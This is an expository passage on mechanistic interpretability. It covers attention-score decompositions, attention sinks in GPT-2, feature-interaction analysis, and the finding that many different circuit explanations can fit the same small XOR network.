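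Reading the two tables together can reveal mistakes that a model must make. One head in their study helped complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends from both "in" and "at" back to "keep", which makes "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the effect of "keep" has the same direction for every token that attends to it. The interacting-entities model of Ustaomeroglu and Qu has the same restriction.

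In deeper models, the products alone are not enough, because earlier layers change the vectors that heads receive. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) combines an analysis of the weights with interventions to explain why GPT-2-style models attend so much to the first token. It identifies three interacting parts: a learned bias in the queries, the first feedforward layer's transformation of the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. But each part is missing from at least one other model that has sinks, so the explanation does not apply to all transformers.

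A newer approach replaces the coordinates of the token vectors with features, directions that another algorithm has learned and that often correspond to recognisable concepts. If the attending token is a sum of features p_f and the attended token is a sum of features r_g, the score splits into one term for each pair:

score = Σ_f Σ_g p_f C r_gᵀ.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath et al., 2025) uses this kind of decomposition to study why a head attends where it does. The decomposition identifies which combinations of features produce a high score. Neither an attention map nor a single matrix entry can show this.

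For given features, changing how C splits into queries and keys does not change any term, but choosing different features can. In the running example, token 1's score for token 2 is (2, 1)·(1, 2) = 4. If we write (1, 2) as (1, 0) + (0, 2), each feature contributes 2. If we write it as (1, 1) + (0, 1), the contributions are 3 and 1. Both decompositions are exact, so we cannot determine from C alone which is the better explanation.

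### Several explanations of the same network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards of circuit analysis single out one explanation. They used feedforward networks without attention, small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

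One common strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subset of the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. A match between the algorithm's steps and groups of neurons is perfect if changing the neurons assigned to a step has exactly the same effect as changing that step. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

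Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced these numbers, but none of the networks in the size comparison had only one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

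These counts overstate the number of meaningfully different explanations, because a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. XOR also has only four different inputs apart from noise, so a subset of the network can pass the test without otherwise resembling the whole. The counts fall as tasks are added, which suggests that harder tests would rule out many candidates. But some of the explanations are not duplicates, since two different algorithms matched the same network perfectly.

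One of several replies that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation does not have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people to control it. This will not satisfy someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really uses. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they see little reason to reject an entirely different candidate because it has one more neuron. They consider it more promising to require that an explanation also account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

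Another reply is that large transformers may behave differently from toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but think someone would have to show why the problem disappears. Their larger example is only a small step toward large transformers, and it provides no direct evidence about attention.

This ambiguity differs from that of attention weights because it arises even when every weight is known and fixed. Choosing a canonical form for C and W does not reduce it, and an explanation that holds for all equivalent weights can still have competing explanations. Further interventions can sometimes decide between them. Suppose two circuits both compute XOR, and we delete from the full network a neuron that only the first contains. If the network no longer computes XOR, the second circuit cannot be the whole explanation. If the network still computes XOR after this deletion,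 and also after the deletion of a neuron that only the second contains, the circuits may be backups for each other, and there may be no single answer to which one the network uses.
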